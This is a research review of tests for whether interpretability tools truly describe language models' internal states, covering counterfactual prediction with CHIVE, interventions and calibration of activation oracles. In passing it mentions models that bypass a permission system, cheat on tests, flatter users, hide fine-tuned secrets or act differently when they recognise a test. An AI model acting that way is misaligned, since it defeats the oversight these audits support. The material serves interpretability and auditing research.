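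Huang and colleagues argue that an assistant that succeeds at such tasks must have learned something true about the model's internal structure. A companion post, *scalable end to end interpretability*, makes explicit that the task must be one nobody could do well without such knowledge. Predicting web text does not clearly meet this condition, because a decoder could recover the middle stretch of words from the activations and continue it as any language model would. The decoder also had to predict the passage's real continuation, not the target model's output. Training it on the target model's own probabilities instead gave slightly worse results.

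Concept labels can also be useful without being true. In one conversation, the target model had been told that its user had "male-pattern genetic predispositions". Two of the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Neither name was in the conversation, but both labels correctly indicated that the user was male.

### How CHIVE finds and tests behaviors

Most tests of counterfactual simulatability plant a known hint in the prompt, because varied behaviors with verified causes are hard to collect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this collection in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three of them on NLAs, so their negative result does not come from opponents of these methods.

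CHIVE has four steps:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes/no question that defines it.
3. An investigating agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and measures how often the behavior now occurs. It usually tries 10 to 15 edits.
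4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function named randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually claimed that the call returns numbers from 2 to 9. The investigating agent found the following error rates.

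| Version of the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with max and min | 87% |
| Parameters renamed a and b | 3% |
| Only max renamed, to a | 17% |
| Only min renamed, to offset | 7% |
| Parameters renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added on what the parameters do | 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

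The names max and min together suggest the limits of a range, and Gemma relied on the names rather than the arithmetic. The rest of the script had no noticeable effect.

Karvonen and colleagues treat such explanations as possibly incomplete and use only the measured outcomes as correct answers. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and they left out edits with shifts in between. With 30 answers on each side, chance can easily move a rate by ten points, so the wide gap keeps out most borderline cases. The false claims are plausible because each was a hypothesis the agent had thought worth testing.

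### No uplift from three tools

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions it could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. A single query to the NLA could return descriptions of 32 activations. The score is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors:

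| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried more queries, more activations per query, a second target model, and a set of 4,433 claims not filtered for quality. They also had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. None of this made the tools helpful, so careless use probably doesn't explain the result.

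The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four in five of these changes were toward "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the tool made it more sceptical but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

The researchers searched the NLA's output for statements that the edited feature caused the behavior. Of 479 claims where the edit did change the behavior, only 3 (0.6%) came with such a statement. When the researchers read the description at every token of the transcript, instead of only at the tokens the predictor chose, the share rose to 1.2%. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behavior, but the transcript had already shown both.

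Weaker clues turned up for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Used alone, they predicted the answers somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved it by only 0.001.

The NLA's descriptions helped the predictor in some cases and misled it in others. Karvonen and colleagues report that on randomNum, the NLA described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch. The user had named no channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", a default value it had copied from an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc for his fame and that changing the default would make no difference. With the transcript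 alone, the predictor had leaned slightly toward the right answer.

### The hint-influence test

Bazzani and Mossing built a narrower test of the same kind. Qwen3-8B answered 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square next to one option. The square marked the right answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the misleading square and asked again. If Qwen then answered correctly, the square had influenced it, and if it gave the same wrong answer, the square had not. They asked each version five times and kept only questions with a consistent answer, which left 438 cases of each type, matched for difficulty.

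Claude Opus 4.8 then reads an NLA description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 other descriptions labelled as influenced or not, and estimates the probability that the hint influenced Qwen. The correct answer depends on what Qwen would have done if the text had been different, whereas the answer in the earlier task with black squares was a fact about the text.

The score rose during the first 100 iterations of NLA training and then stopped improving. Bazzani and Mossing also tried feeding activations from many layers to the verbalizer, adding information from earlier positions, and rewarding accurate claims. These changes improved most of their other scores but not this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about counterfactuals, and that the descriptions already report the information that is there.

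### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used the measured outcomes as training data. In each example, the target model has answered a prompt and must then reply yes or no to one claim about an edit to that prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

Both models improved on conversations from a source they had not trained on, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also improved on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. In one of these tests, a user describes a personal dispute and adds an opinion about who is to blame. The model must then predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterward, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% where it had not.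 The larger model learned to rank the cases better, but still answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

Models can therefore learn to predict behavior and carry that skill over to new settings. It is less clear whether they do this by reading their own internal states. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), by contrast, reports an advantage for a model judging itself. That project trained a separate "observer" role within Qwen3.6-27B, partly on CHIVE-style questions. The observer reached a mean AUROC of 0.907 at detecting behavior such as flattery and cheating on tests, against 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two other models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. However, an outside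 model that read the transcripts scored 0.828 without this training, so the two low scores may reflect a poor fit between those models and the training.

Training models to write explanations was less successful. Karvonen and colleagues gave the trained models' free-form explanations to other language models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This complicates the criterion, since whether a description is good then depends on who reads it.

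### Can a true description fail the test?

Defenders of verbalizers can reply that the test was too restrictive. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor change prompts or activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result therefore doesn't cover an auditor who gets a hypothesis from a description and then tests it by changing the activations.

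The activations may also lack the information that the tools were tested on. An activation comes from a single run of the model, while a claim about the effect of editing the prompt compares that run with another. An activation might well encode that randomNum picks a number between min and max. But whether the model inferred this from the names or from the rest of the script depends on how its weights would process a different prompt. If activations don't contain such facts, no verbalizer could truthfully report them, and the low scores are not evidence that its descriptions are false. Karvonen and colleagues consider this possible, but they also allow that the information is present and current tools miss it. The flat scores on hint influence fit the first explanation somewhat better, though all of Bazzani and Mossing's variants had the same reconstruction objective, which doesn't directly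 reward reporting such information.

More fundamentally, a true report of a state need not predict behavior. Gemma may have represented xqc as a famous streamer while copying the name from a default value. The description would then be true, and the predictor's mistake would be to assume that this state caused the behavior. False descriptions can also predict well, as the labels about Jeff and Luis did. Šekrst and Geld point out that a behavioral test can only separate accounts that imply different behavior. If two accounts of a model's reasons lead to the same predictions on every prompt tried, they get the same score, even if only one is true.

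A co-author of the CHIVE paper, commenting on its forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, calls it a fair test of the tools and counts the result against them, but doesn't regard it as the strongest case for them, because they should be most useful where experiments on prompts are impractical. For example, a convincing fake opportunity to kill someone is hard to build, so such experiments can't easily show whether a model held back from serious harm only because it recognized a test. The same kinds of tools have also helped audit models fine-tuned to hide something.

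Some defenders also value descriptions mainly as a source of ideas about causes. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs, including the unexpected replies in Russian and the planned rhymes. They described each behavior without giving its cause and asked two Claude models trained before the NLA work for their five best guesses at the cause. The cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors guessing, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and someone has to notice a behavior before a model can guess its cause. But the result weakens the claim that the NLA found causes nobody would have considered.

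These replies mainly defend claims about what an activation encodes, but such claims often imply predictions about behavior. Karvonen and colleagues cite a recent audit in which the auditors reported that a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. This seems to describe only a state, but it is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it viewed the bypass differently, which is a prediction about behavior. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive until the tools pass a test like theirs.

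## The view that a true description must hold up under intervention

The intervention criterion requires researchers to keep the prompt fixed, change the internal state that the description is about, and check whether the output changes as the description implies. If a state makes the model rhyme on "rabbit", changing that state should change the rhyme. Editing the prompt can't show which state caused the output to change, because it changes everything the model computes from the altered words.

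Šekrst and Geld consider an explanation faithful only if the state it describes performs the function attributed to it. An intervention can refute such a claim, but they think a reconstruction score cannot. The intervention test is also independent of the description, because the wording does not affect how the altered model responds.

### From Dallas to Austin

Šekrst and Geld take their standard example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorized a similar sentence in training.

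To find out, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model, which imitates the original using 30 million features that often have a recognizable meaning. On this prompt, features for Texas linked those for Dallas to those for saying "Austin". The original model might have worked differently, so the researchers tested the link by changing the corresponding activity there. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

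This is strong evidence for the two-step account. A model that had only memorized the sentence would not be expected to produce the capital of California. The researchers also chose their feature labels before measuring the effects, so they could not fit the labels to the results.

However, this example was selected from the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Šekrst and Geld point out that the features belong to the replacement model, while the answer "Sacramento" comes from the original. They think the test is still partly independent of the replacement, because a replacement that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that then failed to appear.

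### Harding's three conditions

The Dallas experiment relies on a definition of what it means for a state to represent Texas. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives such a definition, using conditions common in the philosophy of cognitive science. Under this definition, a model's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property.

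A successful probe is enough to meet the information condition. For the use condition, Harding describes an ideal intervention a, which turns an activation h into a(h) and makes probes for the property less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the probe g gives every answer the same probability. Nobody knows how later layers actually decode the property, so the inequality must hold for every successful probe that plausibly decodes it the way they do. Probes for all other properties must make nearly the same predictions as before. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information.

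The intervention must change the model's output in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an intervention removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move toward 50% each. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but it still favors the singular verb, so the intervention has evidently disturbed something else.

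Researchers test for misrepresentation by correcting the state instead of erasing it. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher pushes the activation toward "noun" without changing its other properties. If the suspicion is right, BERT should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. If a verbalizer had described "waltzes" as a verb, this intervention could show that the description was true of BERT's state, though false of the sentence.

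Philosophers disagree about the last condition, misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but leaves this one out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also considers Harding's definition of representation unsuitable for a general account because it is relative to a particular task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps all three conditions. It argues that when part of a network treats two different inputs as the same, it is natural to call this misrepresentation, which may help explain a wrong output. The dispute makes little difference to verbalizers because both papers keep a condition like use, the condition that probes and reconstruction scores leave untested.

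### Information that a model carries but does not use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed how much the information a probe can read from a network's activations can differ from the information the network uses. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from BERT's activations, then removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this on what was left, with a new probe each time, until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words from the altered activations.

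Removing anything from an activation can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. This is high because the words were visible in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Words predicted, property removed | Words predicted, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
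| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect the start of a phrase from BERT's activations with 85% accuracy, yet removing this information did not harm word prediction. Removing information about parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. They also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but the evidence is weaker, because erasing them took 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

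The finding about phrases applies only to one stage of the computation, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. Still, the experiment shows that a description such as "this word begins a phrase" can be accurate for an activation even when the next computation barely depends on it.

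Later philosophical work makes the same distinction. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), smoke carries information about fire without representing it, and a system can carry much information about something that none of its states represents. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the objection that probes find correlations too easily. One reply is to alter the activity pattern that a probe decodes as a claim, such as "there is a black tile on e4" in a board game, and observe the effects.

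### Steering with an edited description

A natural language autoencoder makes such interventions easy to set up, because its reconstructor turns text into vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to replace the rabbit in the planned rhyme with a mouse. If z is the original description, z′ the edited one and R the reconstructor, the direction of the edit is Δ = R(z′) − R(z). The researchers added it to the target model's activation h at the line break:

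h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. At α = 0.5 and above, no completions ended in "rabbit", but fewer than 80% ended in "mouse" or "house", and some were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried direct patching, in which the vector rebuilt from the edited description replaces the activation. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but in Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. Patching is a harsher test than steering because it discards whatever the description failed to capture, which steering leaves in place. The failure in Opus 4.6 therefore doesn't show that the description was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be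 spread over several tokens, or be reconstructed imperfectly.

Im and colleagues give a reason to take the last possibility seriously. In their experiment with a DeepSeek model, edits trained to match activations recovered much less of the intended behavior than edits trained to match outputs. A reconstructor is also trained to match activations, so even if an edited description correctly described the state that would produce "mouse", the reconstructor could still build a vector that doesn't have the right effect on later layers.

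The poem experiment has a more basic weakness. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might promote that word in any context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the edit did not name the new answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. That line changed the model's answers from always odd to almost always even. The reward never appeared in the model's responses, but it did appear in the NLA descriptions.

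The researchers took descriptions of the activation at the end of the reward instruction and changed "rewarded" to "penalized". They averaged the edit over five descriptions, added it at that token, and repeated the procedure ten times. Odd numbers became much more common than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the effect must have passed through something that connects the reward to the choice.

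This is better evidence than the mouse, but the setting is fragile. The size of the reward and small changes to the prompt both affect whether the model answers with odd or even numbers. The researchers report that the experiment apparently doesn't replicate on the public version of the model.

### Injecting a known concept

Steering with an edited description tests whether the text leads to a vector that changes behavior. In the reverse test, researchers add a concept to the target model's activations while the model processes an unrelated text, then check whether the verbalizer mentions the concept. Because the concept doesn't occur in the text, a verbalizer that only reconstructed the input would miss it.

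Bazzani and Mossing did this with 58 concepts in Qwen3-8B. For each concept, they computed a steering vector by contrasting activations with and without it, then added the vector at layer 12 at various strengths. They chose layer 12 because, of the several layers they tried, steering there changed the model's output most effectively and coherently, so the injected concepts generally did affect the output.

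Bazzani and Mossing trained their standard NLA on activations from layer 24, but it reported the injected concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. By layer 24, the model has processed the injected vector through twelve more layers, and the concept may be weaker or take a different form. A description of layer 24 that omits the concept could therefore be accurate about that layer and still miss a cause of the model's behavior. A version that received activations from 28 layers detected the concepts more often. Bazzani and Mossing consider this unsurprising because its input came from nearer the point of injection.

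Another result shows that accuracy about the input text can conflict with accuracy about the activation. Bazzani and Mossing gave their NLAs 50 extra rounds of training in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, but sensitivity to injected concepts fell, probably because an injected concept is absent from the text and mentioning it looks like a false claim. Such training may teach a verbalizer to omit contents of the activation that have no visible source in the text, which are often what an auditor is looking for.

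With concept injection, the experimenters know the correct answer, which they never do for a natural activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a related method to raise and lower a model's awareness of being tested. But an injected vector may be stronger and cleaner than anything the model produces by itself, and so easier to detect than a faint natural thought. The test also doesn't check the rest of a verbalizer's description, which can contain invented details even when it correctly names the injected concept.

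### Training models to predict interventions

Interventions take too much work to run for every sentence a verbalizer writes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran many interventions in advance and used the results as training data.

One of their experiments uses pairs of sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", each followed by a list of possible answers. While the target model processes the Paris sentence, the researchers replace its activations at one token and one block of layers with an average taken from the Rome run. They record whether the most likely answer changes, and to what. A second model, the explainer, receives the sentence, the inserted activation and its location, and has to state the outcome, for example that the answer would change to Italy. An explanation counts as an exact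 match only if it correctly states both whether the answer changes and what it changes to.

| Target model | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, without the activation | Explained by itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 59.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 45.2% | 3.2% |

Training made a large difference, and each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to describe itself in a way another model can't.

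The results without the activation complicate this reading. An explainer trained without the inserted vector lost only about four percentage points, and Qwen3-8B without the vector still did better than Llama-3.1-8B with it. Most of the success must therefore come from the sentence and the location. In the Llama data, for instance, the output changed whenever the replaced token was the alternative answer in the list, so an explainer could learn from the location alone that the output would change. Self-explainers also have an advantage that doesn't require reading activations. It is easier to predict what an intervention changes given the target's original answer, which a copy of the target is well placed to produce.

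An explainer also does better when it shares coordinates with the model it explains. In the paper's main experiment, Li and colleagues trained explainers to describe which inputs activate a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B, and scored the descriptions by how well they predicted the direction's activity on real text. On full activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100 when it explained itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6, or 33.8 when the researchers first trained a map from the small model's coordinates to its own.

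The researchers also removed misleading or irrelevant hints from multiple-choice questions and had the explainers predict the effect. Qwen3-8B was right about itself 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, found that two models of the same size predicted each other as well as themselves. Their edits to real conversations varied much more than these hints, which all had one fixed form.

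An explainer of this sort meets the intervention criterion more directly than any NLA because it is trained to predict the result of an intervention. Its statements are therefore narrow. It can predict that replacing a vector would change "France" to "Italy", but it doesn't describe what the vector encodes or what else depends on it. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations with more rigorous methods in high-stakes cases.

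### How an intervention can mislead

Šekrst and Geld accept that the reward experiment shows that the state causally affects the model's choice, but they question what the state is. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model might respond to it as it would to an extra sentence in the prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The original state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs, and steering could have the same effect in each case. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need a test that should give different results depending on what the state is. If the state were only a tendency to write even numbers, for example, the edit should not change the model's answer to a question about which numbers earn the reward.

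The same worry applies to any intervention that adds something. Pushing an activation toward "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" even if it had never planned to write "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence against this for Claude 3.5 Haiku's poem. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", at each token in turn. This affected the final word only at the line break. A general push toward a word would probably have worked at other positions too, so the result supports the claim that the model keeps its plan at the line break.

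Steering can also put a model into a state that would never occur in normal use. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself, and the garbled couplets suggest that the model could not always process the result properly. The model's behavior in such a state shows what it can do, which may differ from what it did on the original prompt. Harding proposes changing the activation as little as possible and comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size. But one vector carries many properties, some of which always occur together in the training data. Harding suggests that it may then be indeterminate which of them the activation represents.

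Copying activations from a real run avoids some of these problems. Im and colleagues used this method to check where a user's suggestion takes effect. When a prompt suggested that the author of a story was in the wrong, the accuracy of the DeepSeek model's verdicts fell from 72.3% to 62.5%, though the researchers found that the model acknowledged the suggestion in only 113 of 500 responses. Their learned edits pointed to the words of the question and to punctuation and line breaks. They copied the activations at those tokens from a run with a different prompt and concluded that these positions carry a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. An auditor who read descriptions only at the meaningful words of the response could easily have missed that influence.

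An intervention can also fail to change the output even when the description is true, because a model may have more than one route to the same output. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model gets from Dallas to Austin both through Texas and by a shortcut that skips it. If the shortcut alone had been strong enough, suppressing Texas would have left the answer unchanged, and a researcher might have wrongly concluded that Texas played no part. So an intervention that has no effect is much weaker evidence than one that produces a specific predicted change. Researchers can block several routes at once, but that takes the model still further from its normal states.

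Finally, a true report of an unused state fails the test. The phrase boundaries in BERT were readable, and a verbalizer that mentioned them would have described the activation correctly. Defenders of the criterion can reply that such a state carries information without representing anything, but this partly depends on how one defines "represent". *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* limits its account to states whose content affects later processing, and explicitly doesn't claim that this is the only legitimate sense of "representation". The criterion therefore suits claims about what a state does but is too strict for claims about what an activation encodes. An auditor may also want to know about unused states, since a user's age encoded in a model's activations might affect the next answer even if it doesn't affect the current one.

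## The view that a truthful translator must be calibrated

A verbalizer can write hundreds of sentences about a single response. Many will be wrong, and no auditor has time to test each one by intervention. Lek and colleagues checked the assertions of four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of them. In one of their examples, the text gave a performer's stage name and real name, but the description gave three different real names, all wrong, in the same factual tone.

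Under the calibration criterion, such errors are tolerable if the verbalizer indicates how likely each claim is to be right. Similarly, if it rains on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, people can plan around the forecasts even though some of those days stay dry. An auditor with a calibrated verbalizer could act on claims with 95% confidence, run further tests on those with 60%, and ignore those with 10%. If the verbalizer's confidence is consistently too high, these cutoffs will be too low and the auditor will act on more false claims.

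The criterion applies to a translator's record over many claims, so it can't establish that any single description is true. Its practical appeal is that it would let people use a translator that is often wrong.

### Scoring a stated confidence

A verbalizer is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(claim is true | confidence = c) = c

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far a set of confidences is from the outcomes:

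B = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and a confidence of 50% in every claim scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that nobody can improve their expected score by stating a confidence other than the real probability. Suppose a claim has probability p of being true and the verbalizer gives it confidence c. The expected penalty is

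p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero only when c equals p. The second term doesn't depend on c, and it is small when the verbalizer's claims are very likely or very unlikely to be true. A good score therefore requires both calibration and the ability to separate true claims from false ones.

Four invented verbalizers, each making 100 claims, show how calibration differs from accuracy and from informativeness.

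| Verbalizer | Confidence | True claims | Calibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% in every claim | 60 | Yes | 0.240 |
| B | 90% in 60 claims (54 true), 15% in 40 claims (6 true) | 60 | Yes | 0.105 |
| C | 100% in every claim | 80 | No | 0.200 |
| D | 100% in every claim, and every claim is "this is some text" | 100 | Yes | 0 |

A and B are equally accurate and both calibrated, but only B's confidence helps a reader choose which claims to believe. C is more accurate than both but is miscalibrated. D gets a perfect score even though it describes nothing.

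Because the Brier score combines two qualities, researchers usually also report each one separately. For the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort the claims into bands of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each band. A's ECE is 0 and C's is 0.20. They also use the AUROC, as in the CHIVE tests, to measure how often a true claim gets a higher confidence than a false one, counting ties as half. A scores 0.5, no better than chance, and B scores 0.875.

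### Five sources of confidence

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, by Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, is the first systematic study of whether an oracle's confidence matches its accuracy. It uses the secret-word task from Karvonen and colleagues, which suits the purpose because every answer is clearly right or wrong. Without activations, an oracle could be right at most one time in twenty.

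The study covers four oracles, built on Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. For each there are 20 target models with different secret words. The researchers combined every word with 100 prompts for the target model and three wordings of the question to the oracle, which gives 6,000 samples per oracle for each method. They compared five ways to get an answer with a confidence:

- **Log probability.** The oracle writes its most likely answer, and the confidence is the product of the probabilities of the answer word's tokens.
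- **Agreement.** The oracle answers the same question 20 times with some randomness. The most frequent word is the answer, and its share of the 20 is the confidence.
- **Written number.** After answering, the oracle has to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.
- **Fixed labels.** The oracle gets the same question about confidence, but the software reads off the probabilities of five labels, from "very low" to "very high". The confidence in the table below is the probability of "very high".
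- **Forced choice.** The software computes the oracle's probability for each of the 20 possible words and divides by their total. The word with the largest share is the answer, and that share is the confidence.

Each cell gives the ECE, where lower is better, and then the AUROC, where higher is better.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
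| Agreement | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Written number | 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |
| Fixed labels | 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Forced choice | 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |

Forced choice separated right answers from wrong ones best on every oracle, and the written number was always worst on both measures. The order of the other three methods varied. For three of the oracles, the researchers had also chosen the layer with the highest accuracy on this task, which an auditor without known answers could not do. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% at one layer and 6% at another.

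### When the auditor can list the possible answers

Forced choice also raised the oracles' accuracy, from between 22% and 43% with free text to between 53% and 65%.

Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain to competition between possible wordings. An oracle's probabilities must add up to 1 over everything it could write, and generic words such as "secret" and "password" take up much of this total, as can a plain "yes". At least 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates, and many repeated a word from the question. Forced choice found the secret word in 32% to 48% of the cases where the free-text answer was wrong. Even where none of 20 sampled answers contained the secret word, forced choice found it about a quarter of the time, against 5% for random guessing, so the oracle had evidently extracted more from the activation than its written answers showed.

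The confidence was good enough to act on. If an auditor kept only the more confident half of each oracle's forced-choice answers, at least nine in ten of those kept would be right.

However, forced choice requires a complete list of candidate answers. The shares always add up to 1, so if the true answer is missing, the oracle must divide all its confidence among wrong answers, and may give most of it to one of them. An auditor can write a complete list when the question is which of five programming languages a model is about to use, but not when looking for an unknown hidden objective.

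### When the oracle answers in free text

Measuring agreement over 20 samples avoids part of the wording problem. "Moon", "the moon" and "The word is moon" are separate strings with separate probabilities, but the software counts them as the same answer. The share of samples that give this answer therefore estimates the oracle's total probability for it.

This share is a calibrated confidence only if it matches how often the oracle is right, and nothing in the method guarantees that. The match depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. At a temperature of 0.3, Gemma-2-9B gave nearly the same answer every time, right or wrong, and its ECE was 0.613. At a temperature of 1.75, its ECE was 0.040. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 for Qwen3-8B to 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B, so an auditor cannot assume that a setting chosen for one oracle will suit another.

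The table uses the default temperature of 1.0, without tuning. At this setting, agreement had a Brier score of 0.183 for the Gemma-2-9B oracle. Giving every answer a confidence of 22%, which is about how often the oracle was right, would have scored slightly better, at about 0.17.

Torrielli and colleagues tuned the temperature on a few labelled words, choosing the value at which average agreement matched accuracy. Five words were enough to bring the ECE on the other words close to its best value. Ten samples per question gave most of the benefit of 20. With more labelled data, a corrected log probability worked about as well and needed only one answer per question.

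### Why the written number failed

Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" after almost every answer. Qwen3.6-27B wrote higher numbers on average for its wrong answers than for its right ones. It stated 100% confidence in two of its samples for the secret word "blue", one right and one wrong. Confidence based on agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

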